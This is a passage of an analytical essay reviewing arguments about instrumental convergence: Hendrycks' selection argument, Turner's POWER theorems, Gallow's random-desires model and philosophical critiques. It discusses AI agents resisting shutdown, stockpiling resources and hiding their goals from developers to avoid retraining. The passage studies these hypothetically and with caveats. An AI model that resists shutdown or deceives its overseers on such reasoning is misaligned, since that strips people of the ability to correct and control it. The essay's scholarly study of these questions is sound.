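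Zador and LeCun's argument rules out an inherited instinct, but Russell's observation shows that an agent can behave the same way because its plan requires it. Like Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, Russell's observation holds only in some situations. Neither his observation nor Zador and LeCun's argument settles how common those situations are. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, objected that the participants should have been debating how likely it is, given a fixed task environment and some beliefs about the agent's objective, that seeking power is the best policy or that the agent will learn to seek it.

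Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes how self-preservation could spread without instinct or planning. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three. He imagines two AIs, one easy to deactivate and the other so integrated into daily operations that removing it is a nuisance. People are more likely to keep the second, so later systems will tend to resemble it.

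Suppose that half of all systems are hard to remove, and that companies renew 90% of these each year but only 60% of the others. New systems are exact copies of the survivors, in proportion to their numbers. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general description of how traits spread, then reduces to

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*.

Here *z* is 1 for a system that is hard to remove and 0 for any other, *w* is its renewal rate, and bars denote averages. Dividing the covariance, 0.075, by the average renewal rate, 0.75, gives 0.1, so the share of systems that are hard to remove rises from 50% to 60% in a year. After five years the share is about 88%.

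Hendrycks replaces the instrumental convergence of earlier accounts with "fitness convergence", the idea that self-protecting systems become common because they spread, whatever their goals and whether or not they have intentions.

Fitness convergence depends on the environment too. If insurers made companies pay more for systems without a simple off switch, that could reverse the renewal rates, and the same equation would then predict a decline. Hendrycks himself says that selfishness, in his sense of spreading one's own information, need not involve self-preservation or power-seeking. An agent might spread more by giving resources to its offspring or sacrificing itself for similar agents. He also thinks an AI obsessed with paperclips would do badly against AIs that were not.

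Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. In their view, Hendrycks starts from this minimal definition but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat natural selection as a matter of degree. AI development is far from the typical case because engineers redesign systems in large steps, borrow ideas from competitors, and deliberately choose what to release.

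Boudry and Friederich propose domestication as a better comparison. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, so many regard the house cat, which generally chooses its own mates, as only partly domesticated. By the same test, an AI system would go feral if it began copying itself without supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that competition among feral AIs could produce dangerous ones. They also warn that domesticated AIs aren't necessarily safe, since an army could deliberately select its most lethal systems.

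Hendrycks anticipated this objection, arguing that developers under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, so that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of aviation, where competition made flying safer because passengers wanted safe flights. The airline Pan Am, for example, went bankrupt partly because of security failures exposed after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and its inner workings are obscure.

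The aviation example shows that competition can reward safety when customers notice failures and punish them. Plane crashes are obvious, but a system that has gradually become difficult to remove might just look like a successful product. The dispute therefore depends on what buyers and regulators reward, which neither side measures.

Deception is a further difficulty for the domestication argument, because an agent that understood how developers were selecting it might behave well only to avoid modification. Boudry and Friederich reply that this presupposes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but not to Bostrom, whose argument their paper sets aside. An agent that cared only about chess would have a reason to hide this from developers who planned to retrain it to play draughts. It would need a goal that the developers wanted to change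 and a realistic chance of fooling them, but it would not need a survival instinct.

The dispute continued in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates these with domestication and going feral. Both sides agree, as Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes, that selection alone does not imply selfishness, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. They disagree mainly about how well breeding works and how near the ecosystem scenario is.

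Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a badly bred dog can injure only a few people, while a company can run one flawed model in millions of conversations. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, a tester who runs 10,000 trials has a 90% chance of never seeing it, but ten million uses would produce about 100 failures.

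Boudry also argues that a deployed model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because succeeding doesn't affect how many copies of it will be made. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who wrote that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that face survival pressures. These arguments count against animal-like drives, but less against fitness convergence, which requires only that some traits spread more than others.

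AI systems that escape human control might not undergo blind selection either. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and his co-authors think that a language model could predict which abilities it needs to replicate and survive, and then find code that provides them. Open Forum compares this to bacteria acquiring resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. Boudry and Friederich likewise expect intelligent systems to direct their own development. Such systems would plan and choose their successors, so Bostrom's argument would describe them better than Darwin's.

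In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) point out that nobody has specified measurable thresholds for when an AI deployment is evolvable enough to need special controls. Müller and his co-authors cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but think it makes the ecosystem scenario possible.

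### Models from different laboratories as repeated trials

If models from several companies all resist shutdown, they may not be separate cases of convergence, because the companies train their models on much of the same text, use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers. By Powell and Mariscal's standard, the result could be a Gouldian repetition, explained mostly by shared inheritance.

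AI architectures, the designs of neural networks, provide a test case. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, lists 14 design features that different research groups invented three to five times each. They include attention, which lets a network give some parts of its input more weight than others, and gating, which controls how much information passes through. When inventions counted only if they came from different fields of application and had no authors in common, the totals for attention and gating each fell from five to four.

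This suggests that some computing problems have few good solutions. But researchers read the work of people they have never written papers with, so groups with no shared authors may still have borrowed from each other. Spiro counts only about 20 major research groups and calculates that convergence per lineage is around 50,000 times as intense as in biology, which he attributes to deliberate search. Borrowing between groups would raise the figure too. His list includes only features invented at least three times, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. And the engineers were all trying to improve performance, so even independent inventions would fill in only one column of the grid.

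Spiro also examined 568 experiments in which researchers removed a major component from a network. Removal reduced performance in 68% of them, made little difference in 19% and improved it in 13%. Beneficial mutations were rarer in the organisms he used for comparison, at between 1% and 6%, but the overall distribution of effects had a similar shape. He concludes that the set of possible designs matters more than the method of search, which would support the premise that different processes find the same solutions. The evidence for this is weak, because Spiro had to reconstruct the biological distributions from published summaries and he acknowledges that any system built from separate modules might give a similar shape.

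Spiro's figures on the models themselves are more relevant to shared behaviour. In a companion study, he asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 questions, and found a correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If every pair of *n* models has the same correlation *ρ*, their average is as informative as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent models. For three models with *ρ* = 0.77, this is about 1.2. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above 1.3. Errors in forecasting may be more or less alike than reactions to a shutdown, so the figure doesn't transfer directly, but it shows how little a count of companies can mean.

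Researchers can partly avoid the problem by putting the same model in different environments, as in the delivery robot example. But models' shared history still matters when researchers ask whether other models would respond in the same way.

### Features of the environment to check

The biological cases suggest which features of an environment to vary. Several of them fit into one inequality. Suppose an agent can pay a cost *k* now to reduce its chance of being stopped by *p*. If it continues, it will achieve *V* after *T* steps, and if someone stops it, *c* will be achieved anyway, by a successor or after a restart. The agent gives each further step of delay a weight of *γ*, between 0 and 1. Avoiding the threat is worthwhile if

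*p* *γ*ᵀ (*V* − *c*) > *k*.

With *p* = 1, *V* = 30, *c* = 0, *k* = 5 and *γ* = 0.9, the left side is about 10.5 when the payoff is 10 steps away, so the agent should protect itself. When the payoff is 20 steps away, the left side falls to about 3.6, and the agent should not. If the payoff is 10 steps away but a successor would achieve 20 of the 30, the left side is about 3.5, so the agent again should not protect itself.

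The table gives a prediction for each feature, assuming that the agent knows about it and that nothing else changes.

| Feature | Biological parallel | Prediction for an artificial agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whether ending is irreversible | Killifish eggs lie dormant through droughts that kill the adults | It resists a pause less than a deletion |
| Cost of avoiding threats | A lizard that hides stops feeding | It protects itself less as the cost rises, and not at all when protection can't work |
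| Whether resources are scarce, storable and defensible | Nutcrackers store seeds for winter, but many seabirds don't defend the open sea | It gathers more than it needs now only if it expects a shortage and can keep the surplus |
| Weight of later payoffs | Salmon unlikely to breed again spend everything on one attempt | It protects itself and stockpiles less if it gives later payoffs little weight |
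| Whether a copy or successor can carry on | Honeybee workers die for a nest in which the queen breeds | It guards itself less, and may guard the copy more |
| Rivals | Sunbirds gain from defending flowers until intruders become too numerous | It defends resources against a few rivals, but gives up when defence costs more than it saves |
| Other routes to the goal | Animals that live among lions rely on speed, armour or venom | It takes fewer resources by force if it can ask or trade for them |

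The prediction about resources depends on the resource. Unused time on a chip is lost, much as uneaten food spoils, but an agent can save money and spend it on computing later. So an agent facing a shortage should stockpile money or reserve future access to chips. It should have no reason to occupy machines it isn't using, unless doing so keeps them available for later.

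## How the structure of an environment makes survival and open options useful

Natural selection applies one standard of success in many environments. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and colleagues, instead keeps the environment fixed and compares which actions are best across many different goals. Its theorems give conditions on an environment under which staying alive and keeping options open are useful for most of those goals.

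### A simple model of an environment

The theorems use a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. The model has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. In each state, the agent chooses from a set of available actions. The current state and chosen action alone determine either the next state or the fixed probability of each possible next state.

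Suppose a robot stands in a hall. It can enter room A directly, or it can step into a corridor that leads to rooms B and C. Every door locks permanently behind it, so each room is a terminal state, meaning a state the agent cannot leave. Shutdown and death are also terminal states.

A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. The planning horizon depends on the discount rate *γ*, because each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by *γ*. A reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value when *γ* = 0.99, but only about a thousandth when *γ* = 0.5. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the total discounted reward.

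### Measuring options with POWER

Turner and colleagues measure a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. They call this its POWER:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* at the start, because the agent's choices can't affect it. The factor in front rescales the result so that an agent collecting the same reward *r* at every step scores *r*.

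Suppose we draw each state's reward uniformly at random from 0 to 1. A robot locked in room A collects the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so the room has a POWER of 1/2. So does a shutdown state. Now suppose the robot is in a room with an open door to a second room, and can stay in either indefinitely. It will settle in the room with the higher reward. The higher of two random draws is 2/3 on average, so the POWER is 2/3. With *n* such rooms it is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 10/11 for ten rooms.

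The agent also has to be able to stay in the states it reaches. If something sends the robot back to the first room after every step in the second, it can spend at most half its time there, and with a long horizon its POWER falls from 2/3 to 7/12.

Shutdown scores 1/2 rather than 0 because the measure has no built-in bias toward being switched on. Some of the random goals give shutdown the highest reward.

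### What "most reward functions" means

POWER depends on the distribution we draw reward functions from. If every reward function we drew gave room A a reward of 1 and everything else 0, room A would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid relying on one distribution by comparing each reward function with its rearrangements, which give the same rewards to different states.

Suppose the robot in the hall is so patient that one step in the corridor makes no difference. The rewards for the three rooms are 10, 5 and 0, in one of six possible orders. Room A has the 10 in two of those orders, so entering it is best in those two and waiting in the corridor is best in the other four.

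The same holds for any other rewards. If a reward function makes room A strictly the best, swapping the rewards of A and B makes waiting the best choice, and so does swapping those of A and C. Each reward function that makes A best therefore has two partners that make waiting best, and no two functions that make A best share a partner. So waiting is optimal for at least two thirds of the rearrangements. The share can be higher when rewards tie. With rewards of 10, 10 and 0, for example, waiting is never worse than entering A. If the corridor led to *n* rooms, the share would be at least *n*/(*n* + 1).

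In the theorems, "most reward functions" favour an action if, among all the rearrangements of a reward function's values, at least as many strictly favour the action as strictly oppose it. This must hold for every reward function, so the result doesn't depend on which values we start with.

But the count gives every rearrangement equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some rearrangements much more likely than others. The two-thirds share is therefore not the probability that a real system will prefer to wait.

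### The theorems and their conditions

Suppose the hall has two doors instead. The left door leads to a lobby with one room beyond it, and the right door leads to a lobby with two rooms beyond it. If we swap the labels of the two lobbies, and of the left room and one of the right rooms, we see that everything the robot could do on the left has a copy on the right, and the right also has one extra room. Proposition 6.9 covers this kind of environment. If the possible futures after one action contain a copy of the futures after another, then for most reward functions the first action is optimal and leads to at least as much POWER, at every discount rate.

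The result about POWER also requires that the robot cannot return to the hall after going left. The result about optimal actions requires that the two doors are the only ways from the hall to the states behind them. The copy must match step for step, so the proposition does not cover the original building, where room A is one step away and the others are two. Turner and colleagues describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy.

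In the original building, the result depends on the planning horizon. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the rewards of the rooms and *w* the reward of the corridor. Waiting is better if

(1 − *γ*)*w* + *γ* max(*b*, *c*) > *a*.

If we draw all four rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of this is the average of the left side, which is 1/2 + *γ*/6. A robot that looks only one step ahead (*γ* = 0) is equally likely to prefer either choice. At *γ* = 0.9 it prefers waiting under 65% of goals, and this share approaches two thirds as *γ* approaches 1. If time in the corridor is worth 0 under every goal, the chance is only 2*γ*/3, so entering room A is better under most goals when *γ* is below 0.75. The salmon's life history involves a similar comparison, between breeding now and surviving, at some cost, to breed later.

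Theorem 6.13 avoids the problem of timing by assuming an agent with unlimited patience, which maximises its average reward per step over endless time. Such an agent cares only about where it ends up, whether in one state for ever or in a cycle of states. Suppose one set of these final outcomes contains a copy of another set, and neither set shares any states with the remaining outcomes. Then for most reward functions, the agent does at least as well by ending up in the larger set. Many more environments meet this condition, including the original building.

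But the theorem leaves out temporary costs, including those that lead some organisms to give up on survival. The delivery robot lost five deliveries by dodging the caretaker, but losing five, or even five thousand, would make no difference to an agent with endless days ahead of it. Turner and colleagues show that differences in POWER persist when *γ* is slightly below 1, but they leave the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work.

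Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state in which the agent could stay for ever. If the agent can reach at least two other such states, it does better under most reward functions to end up somewhere else. This is true of any spot, including the middle of a room, though the agent may still pass through it. The agent can't leave a shutdown state, so to end up elsewhere it has to avoid shutdown altogether. In Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while moving away leaves thousands of outcomes open. Survival is therefore better under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

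The corollary applies only if shutdown is terminal. If an identical copy takes over, like the one at the delivery robot's depot, shutdown shouldn't be modeled as a terminal state, and the corollary doesn't imply that the robot has a reason to resist it.

Reversible moves also matter little to a patient agent. If an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between *b* and *c*, the POWER of the two states differs by at most (*c* − *b*)(1 − *γ*) (Proposition 5.5). With rewards from 0 to 1 and *γ* = 0.99, the limit is 0.01, whereas the difference between a locked room and a choice of two rooms was 1/6. For a less patient agent with *γ* = 0.5, the limit is 0.5, which still allows a large difference.

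Similar arithmetic applies to a temporary shutdown. An agent that is switched off for ten steps and certain to be restarted loses control of a share 1 − *γ*¹⁰ of its discounted future. When *γ* = 0.99, this share is about 10%, so a pause is much less serious than deletion. When *γ* = 0.5, it is 99.9%, and the agent has almost as much reason to resist a pause as a deletion. The prediction that agents will resist pauses less than deletions therefore holds only for agents that give substantial weight to what happens after the pause.

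An action that leads to higher POWER is not always the best one, because POWER rises with every option, including those that a particular agent will never use. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. From the first state, the agent can reach every outcome it can reach from the second, plus one more. But when rewards are random, the agent's favourite outcome can be reached from the second state two times out of three, and going through the first state would then take longer.

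Keeping options open can also be harmless or even beneficial. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer reach any future in which the vase is intact, so the theory suggests that most reward functions favour leaving it alone. None of the theorems is directly about money or materials. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, and they do not establish when seeking POWER would disempower anyone else.

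### Environments in which the effect weakens or disappears

Survival and open options are useful in these models because some actions leave the agent with more possible futures than others. If every action leaves equally many, no action is better than the others for most goals. Imagine a machine that prints A or B every second for an hour, and that nobody can stop or interfere with. The state is the text so far. Each state leads to two new ones and no two paths meet, so the possible futures form a tree that branches evenly. The remaining options have the same structure whichever letter the machine prints, so printing A first is optimal for exactly as many rearrangements as printing B first.

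The machine could still have enormous influence if people read the text and acted on it, and some goals would favour very harmful texts. But nothing that happens in the world can change how many options the machine has, so different goals have no common reason to favour one text over another.

The effect also depends on which goals we count. Suppose a robot chooses between a left and a right button ten times. If it presses left first, its display breaks and stays black, and later presses do nothing. If it presses right first, each of the nine later presses shows either a red or a green picture. The number of distinct outcomes depends on what the robot's goal is about.

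| What the goal depends on | Outcomes if the display breaks | Outcomes if it keeps working | Rearrangements that favour keeping it working |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final picture | 1 | 2 | At least 2/3 |
| The whole sequence of pictures | 1 | 512 | At least 512/513 |
| The whole sequence of presses and pictures | 512 | 512 | No more than favour breaking it |

The environment is the same in all three rows. In the last row, goals can reward the robot for the presses themselves, and the robot can make as many sequences of presses with a broken display as with a working one. Few people would give a machine an arbitrary goal of this kind, but a rule such as "never press the left button" is also about what the agent does rather than what it brings about. An agent that cared only about following such rules would not gain from survival in the way the theorems describe.

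Goals about resources are another exception. Suppose an agent's reward is a weighted sum of the iron, coal and gold it holds at the end of a game. It should gather any resource with a positive weight. If all three weights are negative, it should throw everything away, and swapping the weights among the resources doesn't change this because they are all still negative.

Survival can be useful to an agent without putting it in conflict with people. An AI in a part of the universe where it and people could never affect each other might still benefit from staying switched on and gathering energy. But if it considers only what its actions cause, it would have no reason to seek power over people, because they could not help or hinder it and it could take nothing from them. Conflict also requires an environment in which the agent and people depend on some of the same things.

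Randomness often invalidates the proofs without removing the effect. Suppose the corridor floor has a 10% chance of giving way and dropping the robot into a fourth room, from which it cannot escape. Waiting then has a random outcome while entering room A has a certain one, so no relabelling of states can turn one into the other. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to meet. But if a patient robot's rewards are random numbers from 0 to 1, the chance that waiting is best falls only from 67% to 65%. An environment that fails the condition may therefore still favour the same actions, but showing this requires another method.

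### Whether the description of the states decides the answer

The printing machine suggests that convergence would vanish from almost any model if the description of each state included a record of everything the agent has done. No two paths could then lead to the same state, so the possible futures would form a tree. Turner quotes a critic who imagined a student writing about every action in a blog that nobody reads. Including the blog in the state would make the POWER of all states equal, although an unread blog should hardly affect whether money is useful to the student. Similarly, if someone divided one "game over" state into a million states that look the same to us, most reward functions would favour losing the game.

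In a blog post called *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner replies that we are not free to describe the states as we like. Engineers decide what information an agent receives and which actions it can choose, and these decisions, together with how the task works, determine the states. Saying that Pac-Man's ghost stands for an astronomical number of different endings is a factual claim about the agent's inputs, and it is false. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately.

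This is a good answer to the charge that the results are arbitrary, but it makes them depend on the agent's design as well as its surroundings. Two robots in the same building could have different convergent subgoals because only one receives a log of its own actions. Real language-model agents typically receive something like this log, a running transcript that includes their earlier outputs, so they rarely see the same input twice.

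The case for survival holds up better than the case for other subgoals when the log is included. A student who dies stops writing the blog, and likewise the number of possible logs grows only while the agent is running. An agent with ten more choices between two actions could produce 1,024 different logs if it survived, but only one if it was shut down. Including the log therefore strengthens the argument for avoiding shutdown, though it removes the differences between ways of staying alive. It would remove the argument for survival too only if the log kept recording the agent's choices after shutdown.

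Adding the blog to the state also changes which goals we are counting. Most reward functions in the enlarged model depend on the blog's exact wording. If we count only those that don't depend on the blog at all, we get the original results again. So the dispute is partly about which goals belong in Bostrom's "wide range of final goals", and we can't settle that by describing the environment.

### Agents that do not optimise

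Real agents seldom find the best possible policy. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the argument still holds for agents that don't, as long as people can redirect their decision procedure by changing its settings, such as its reward function. They call a procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings make it choose from the first set, rearranging them makes it choose from the second. If *n* such rearrangements exist and never produce the same settings twice, at least *n* times as many settings make it choose from the second set as from the first.

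In the simplest example, which does not involve rewards, Pac-Man's behaviour depends on a number from 1 to 6. He runs into the ghost if the number is 1 and survives otherwise, so five of the six settings keep him alive. An agent that picks one of the possible endings at random and heads for it will also usually survive the next moment, because most endings come later. But the theorem does not apply to an agent that runs into the ghost whatever its settings, because that agent is not retargetable.

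Whether an environment favours survival can also depend on whether an agent's settings affect how it ranks outcomes or how it ranks individual actions. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down. Under most settings, a procedure that gives each action its own reward and picks the highest will choose one of the other four actions and die. A procedure that compares the eventual consequences will usually climb down.

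A procedure must also be capable enough to reach the outcomes in question. DQN, an early learning algorithm for video games, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing its reward could not make it leave. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would find a sword there, in addition to the key in the first room. If its reward made it stay for the key, swapping the values of the key and the sword would make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, so agents will seek power more often as they become more capable.

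Agents might fail to pursue a subgoal that is useful in their environment because their abilities are limited, just as 11 of Lenski's 12 populations never used the citrate around them. They might also fail to pursue it because they imitate people. A system that copies what people do will not change its behaviour just because someone assigns different rewards to the outcomes.

### What Turner has withdrawn and what he still maintains

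In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicted from these results that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. At the time, he thought there was about a 70% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field changed course.

Two years later, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". He called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and gave his two papers as examples.

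Part of his objection is that he had treated a reward function as the goal of the agent trained with it. In modern training methods, reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and nothing guarantees that the trained system will try to obtain it. We therefore cannot infer how many trained agents will have goals that favour survival from the proportion of reward functions that do.

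Turner also doubts that counting possibilities can predict the results of training. He quotes an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in which a network learns to add four-digit numbers from examples. Almost none of the functions that fit those examples give the right answers for other sums. If counting were a reliable guide, the network would fail on new sums, but in practice it succeeds because training favours some functions over others. Belrose and Pope were criticising the argument that training will probably produce AI systems that scheme against people, but their point applies equally to a count of rearranged goals.

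Turner still regards the theorems as informative about agents that evaluate plans by their outcomes, and he has not withdrawn the proofs. He argues that instrumental convergence always depends on both how an AI turns its goals into plans and what the world allows. He still worries about people building autonomous agents and giving them large projects, and he accepts that training a system to act as an agent may well make it one.

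His reservations therefore weaken the theorems as forecasts of what AI systems will want, but not as descriptions of environments. Several philosophers go further and doubt that agents will pursue a subgoal just because it is useful for most goals. An engineer can still use the theorems to ask how many of the outcomes an agent might aim for would become unreachable if someone switched it off, and whether a restart, a successor or a different task would reduce that number.

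## Why a useful subgoal may still not be pursued

Bostrom infers from a subgoal's usefulness that many agents are likely to pursue it. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two claims in this inference and adds a third:

- Some things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals, in a wide range of situations.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
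- They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Arguments that AI threatens human existence need the third claim, but many statements of the thesis give only the first. Thorstad illustrates the gap with money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money by working for a salary, so the example shows that a thing's usefulness doesn't settle how far an agent will go to get it. The objection is to the inference from usefulness to pursuit, and it rests on the agent's other goals, since the environment in the example strongly favours theft.

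Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, argues against the same inference in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) because a useful subgoal may not be worth the effort. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and he might well fail. Similarly, suppose a second battery would let the delivery robot make 20 extra deliveries, but looking for one takes the time of eight deliveries and succeeds only 30% of the time. The expected gain is six deliveries, fewer than the eight the robot would give up, so it shouldn't look. Searching would be worthwhile if batteries were easy enough to find.

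Some people suggested to Gallow that such costs would be lower for a superintelligence. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so the suggestion assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. This answer goes too far, because how long the search takes and how often it fails depend on the robot's abilities and the building it is in. The search would be worthwhile for more goals if the robot were faster and more reliable.

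### What random desires would favour

Gallow grants Bostrom that a superintelligence could want anything, and asks what we could predict about its choices if its desires were random. His model has a finite number of possible worlds, each of which is a way that things could turn out, including what the agent itself does. A function *D* gives each world a number for how well it satisfies the agent's desires. The agent chooses the act *a* with the highest expected utility,

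EU(*a*) = Σ *P*ₐ(*W*) *D*(*W*),

where *P*ₐ(*W*) is the probability of world *W* if the agent does *a*.

Gallow calls the agent's desires random if they meet three conditions. First, we expect every world to satisfy them to the same degree, *μ*. Second, the degree to which a world satisfies them is as likely to exceed *μ* by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount. Third, learning how much the agent likes some worlds gives us no information about how much it likes the others.

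The agent is therefore equally likely to prefer either of two acts with different expected consequences. For every set of desires, there is an equally probable set in which each world that was above *μ* is the same distance below it, and vice versa, which reverses every preference. If the only choice is whether to allow a shutdown, the agent is as likely to prefer allowing it as preventing it.

When there are more than two acts, some can be more likely to be chosen than others. Gallow counts an act as convergent if a random agent facing *n* acts would choose it with a probability above 1/*n*, which is a low threshold. He finds three biases that raise an act's probability above this threshold.

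Random agents are biased towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with a guaranteed result has the expected utility of a single world, which may be very high or very low. If an act could lead to any of four worlds, its expected utility is an average over them, so it tends to be closer to *μ*. Suppose one act has a guaranteed result, two others each lead to one of four equally likely worlds, and the desires follow a normal distribution. The act with the guaranteed result is then best about 40% of the time and worst about 40% of the time, while the other two are each best about 30% of the time.

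They are also biased towards keeping their desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two worlds, while changing them leads to a single third world. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times out of three.

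Finally, random agents are biased towards acts that allow more choices later, for much the same reason that most goals favoured the corridor over room A. If a random agent sees one of five prizes each day and can take only one in total, it passes up the first day's prize four times out of five.

Gallow shows that this last bias can favor risking death, even though it looks like a reason to stay alive. In one example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a random agent will tend to play. With only two rounds and normally distributed desires, playing in the first round is better about 64% of the time. Death has no special disadvantage in this model, since a random agent is as likely to value a world in which it dies as one in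 which it lives.

The roulette example depends on an environment where the agent can get more choices only by risking its life. In most ordinary situations, an agent gets more choices by avoiding such risks. Gallow accepts that the result depends on the decision, but he doesn't estimate which kinds of decision are common because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to them. His even odds for survival therefore describe an agent whose desires we know nothing about, and don't measure how often survival is useful in the world.

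In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney writes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

### Whether real goals resemble random ones

Gallow posted a draft of his paper online, and the replies focused on his use of random desires. Jeremy Gillen objects in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies* that the even odds apply to pairs of complete plans, while instrumental convergence is about first steps. A plan that begins with improving one's technology may be as likely to lose to a particular rival plan as to beat it, yet nearly all the best plans could still begin that way. This is a good objection to Gallow's own inference, because we usually want to know whether an agent will take a step such as acquiring resources, whatever it does with them afterwards.

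Other readers objected that real goals have a structure that random desires lack. An agent that likes one world will usually like others that closely resemble it. For example, an agent that wants paperclips will be indifferent between two worlds that have the same number of paperclips but different weather. Gallow's third condition rules out this structure.

The two objections support each other. Suppose an agent can turn a dial from 0 to −1 or +1, or first fetch a tool that lets it turn the dial to −10 or +10 instead. If the four positions have independent random values, fetching the tool is best half the time, because it only replaces two options with two others. But if −1 and +1 are so similar that the agent values them equally, it is comparing three values, and two of them require the tool. Fetching the tool is then best two times out of three. More control over the world is useful to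 agents that care more about large differences than small ones, and most goals we can think of would make an agent care in this way.

Gallow replied that he could find no more natural distribution for a thesis about unknown desires, and asked his critics for a better one. One critic argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that actual training produces, and that nobody has shown that distribution to be dangerous. The dispute over structure is about the agent's goals, and structure in those goals doesn't always favour the thesis, because concern for people is also a kind of structure.

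Thorstad describes a thought experiment that resembles the version of Pac-Man with a million "game over" states. He replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. The theorems on power-seeking then imply that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland, so engineers could make agents safe by telling them about it. A more plausible conclusion is that the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, since the dreams are all alike. If so, an environment favours survival only if staying alive leads to outcomes that differ in ways the agent cares about.

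*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid distributions over goals. It derives the direction of an agent's incentive regarding human override from premises about the agent's persistence. But it concedes that the direction of an incentive, without its magnitude, isn't enough to predict what the agent will do, which leaves Thorstad's gap open.

Philosophers have also challenged the inference more directly. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, because an agent that abandons a goal isn't neglecting the means to a goal it still has. Even if this shows that changing goals isn't irrational, a chess robot that judges futures by its present goal will expect fewer wins if it stops caring about chess, so it has a reason to resist the change before it happens. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism,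 Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the inference also requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that existing accounts don't support the conclusions about danger.

### Why power cannot rank every option

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events towards a final outcome. At each point, each strategy it could follow gives a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. The agent has more power when it has a larger set of lotteries available. Tarsney assumes that an agent's goals are equally likely to assign a given list of values to the outcomes in any order, that no goals are impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't require the values to be independent.

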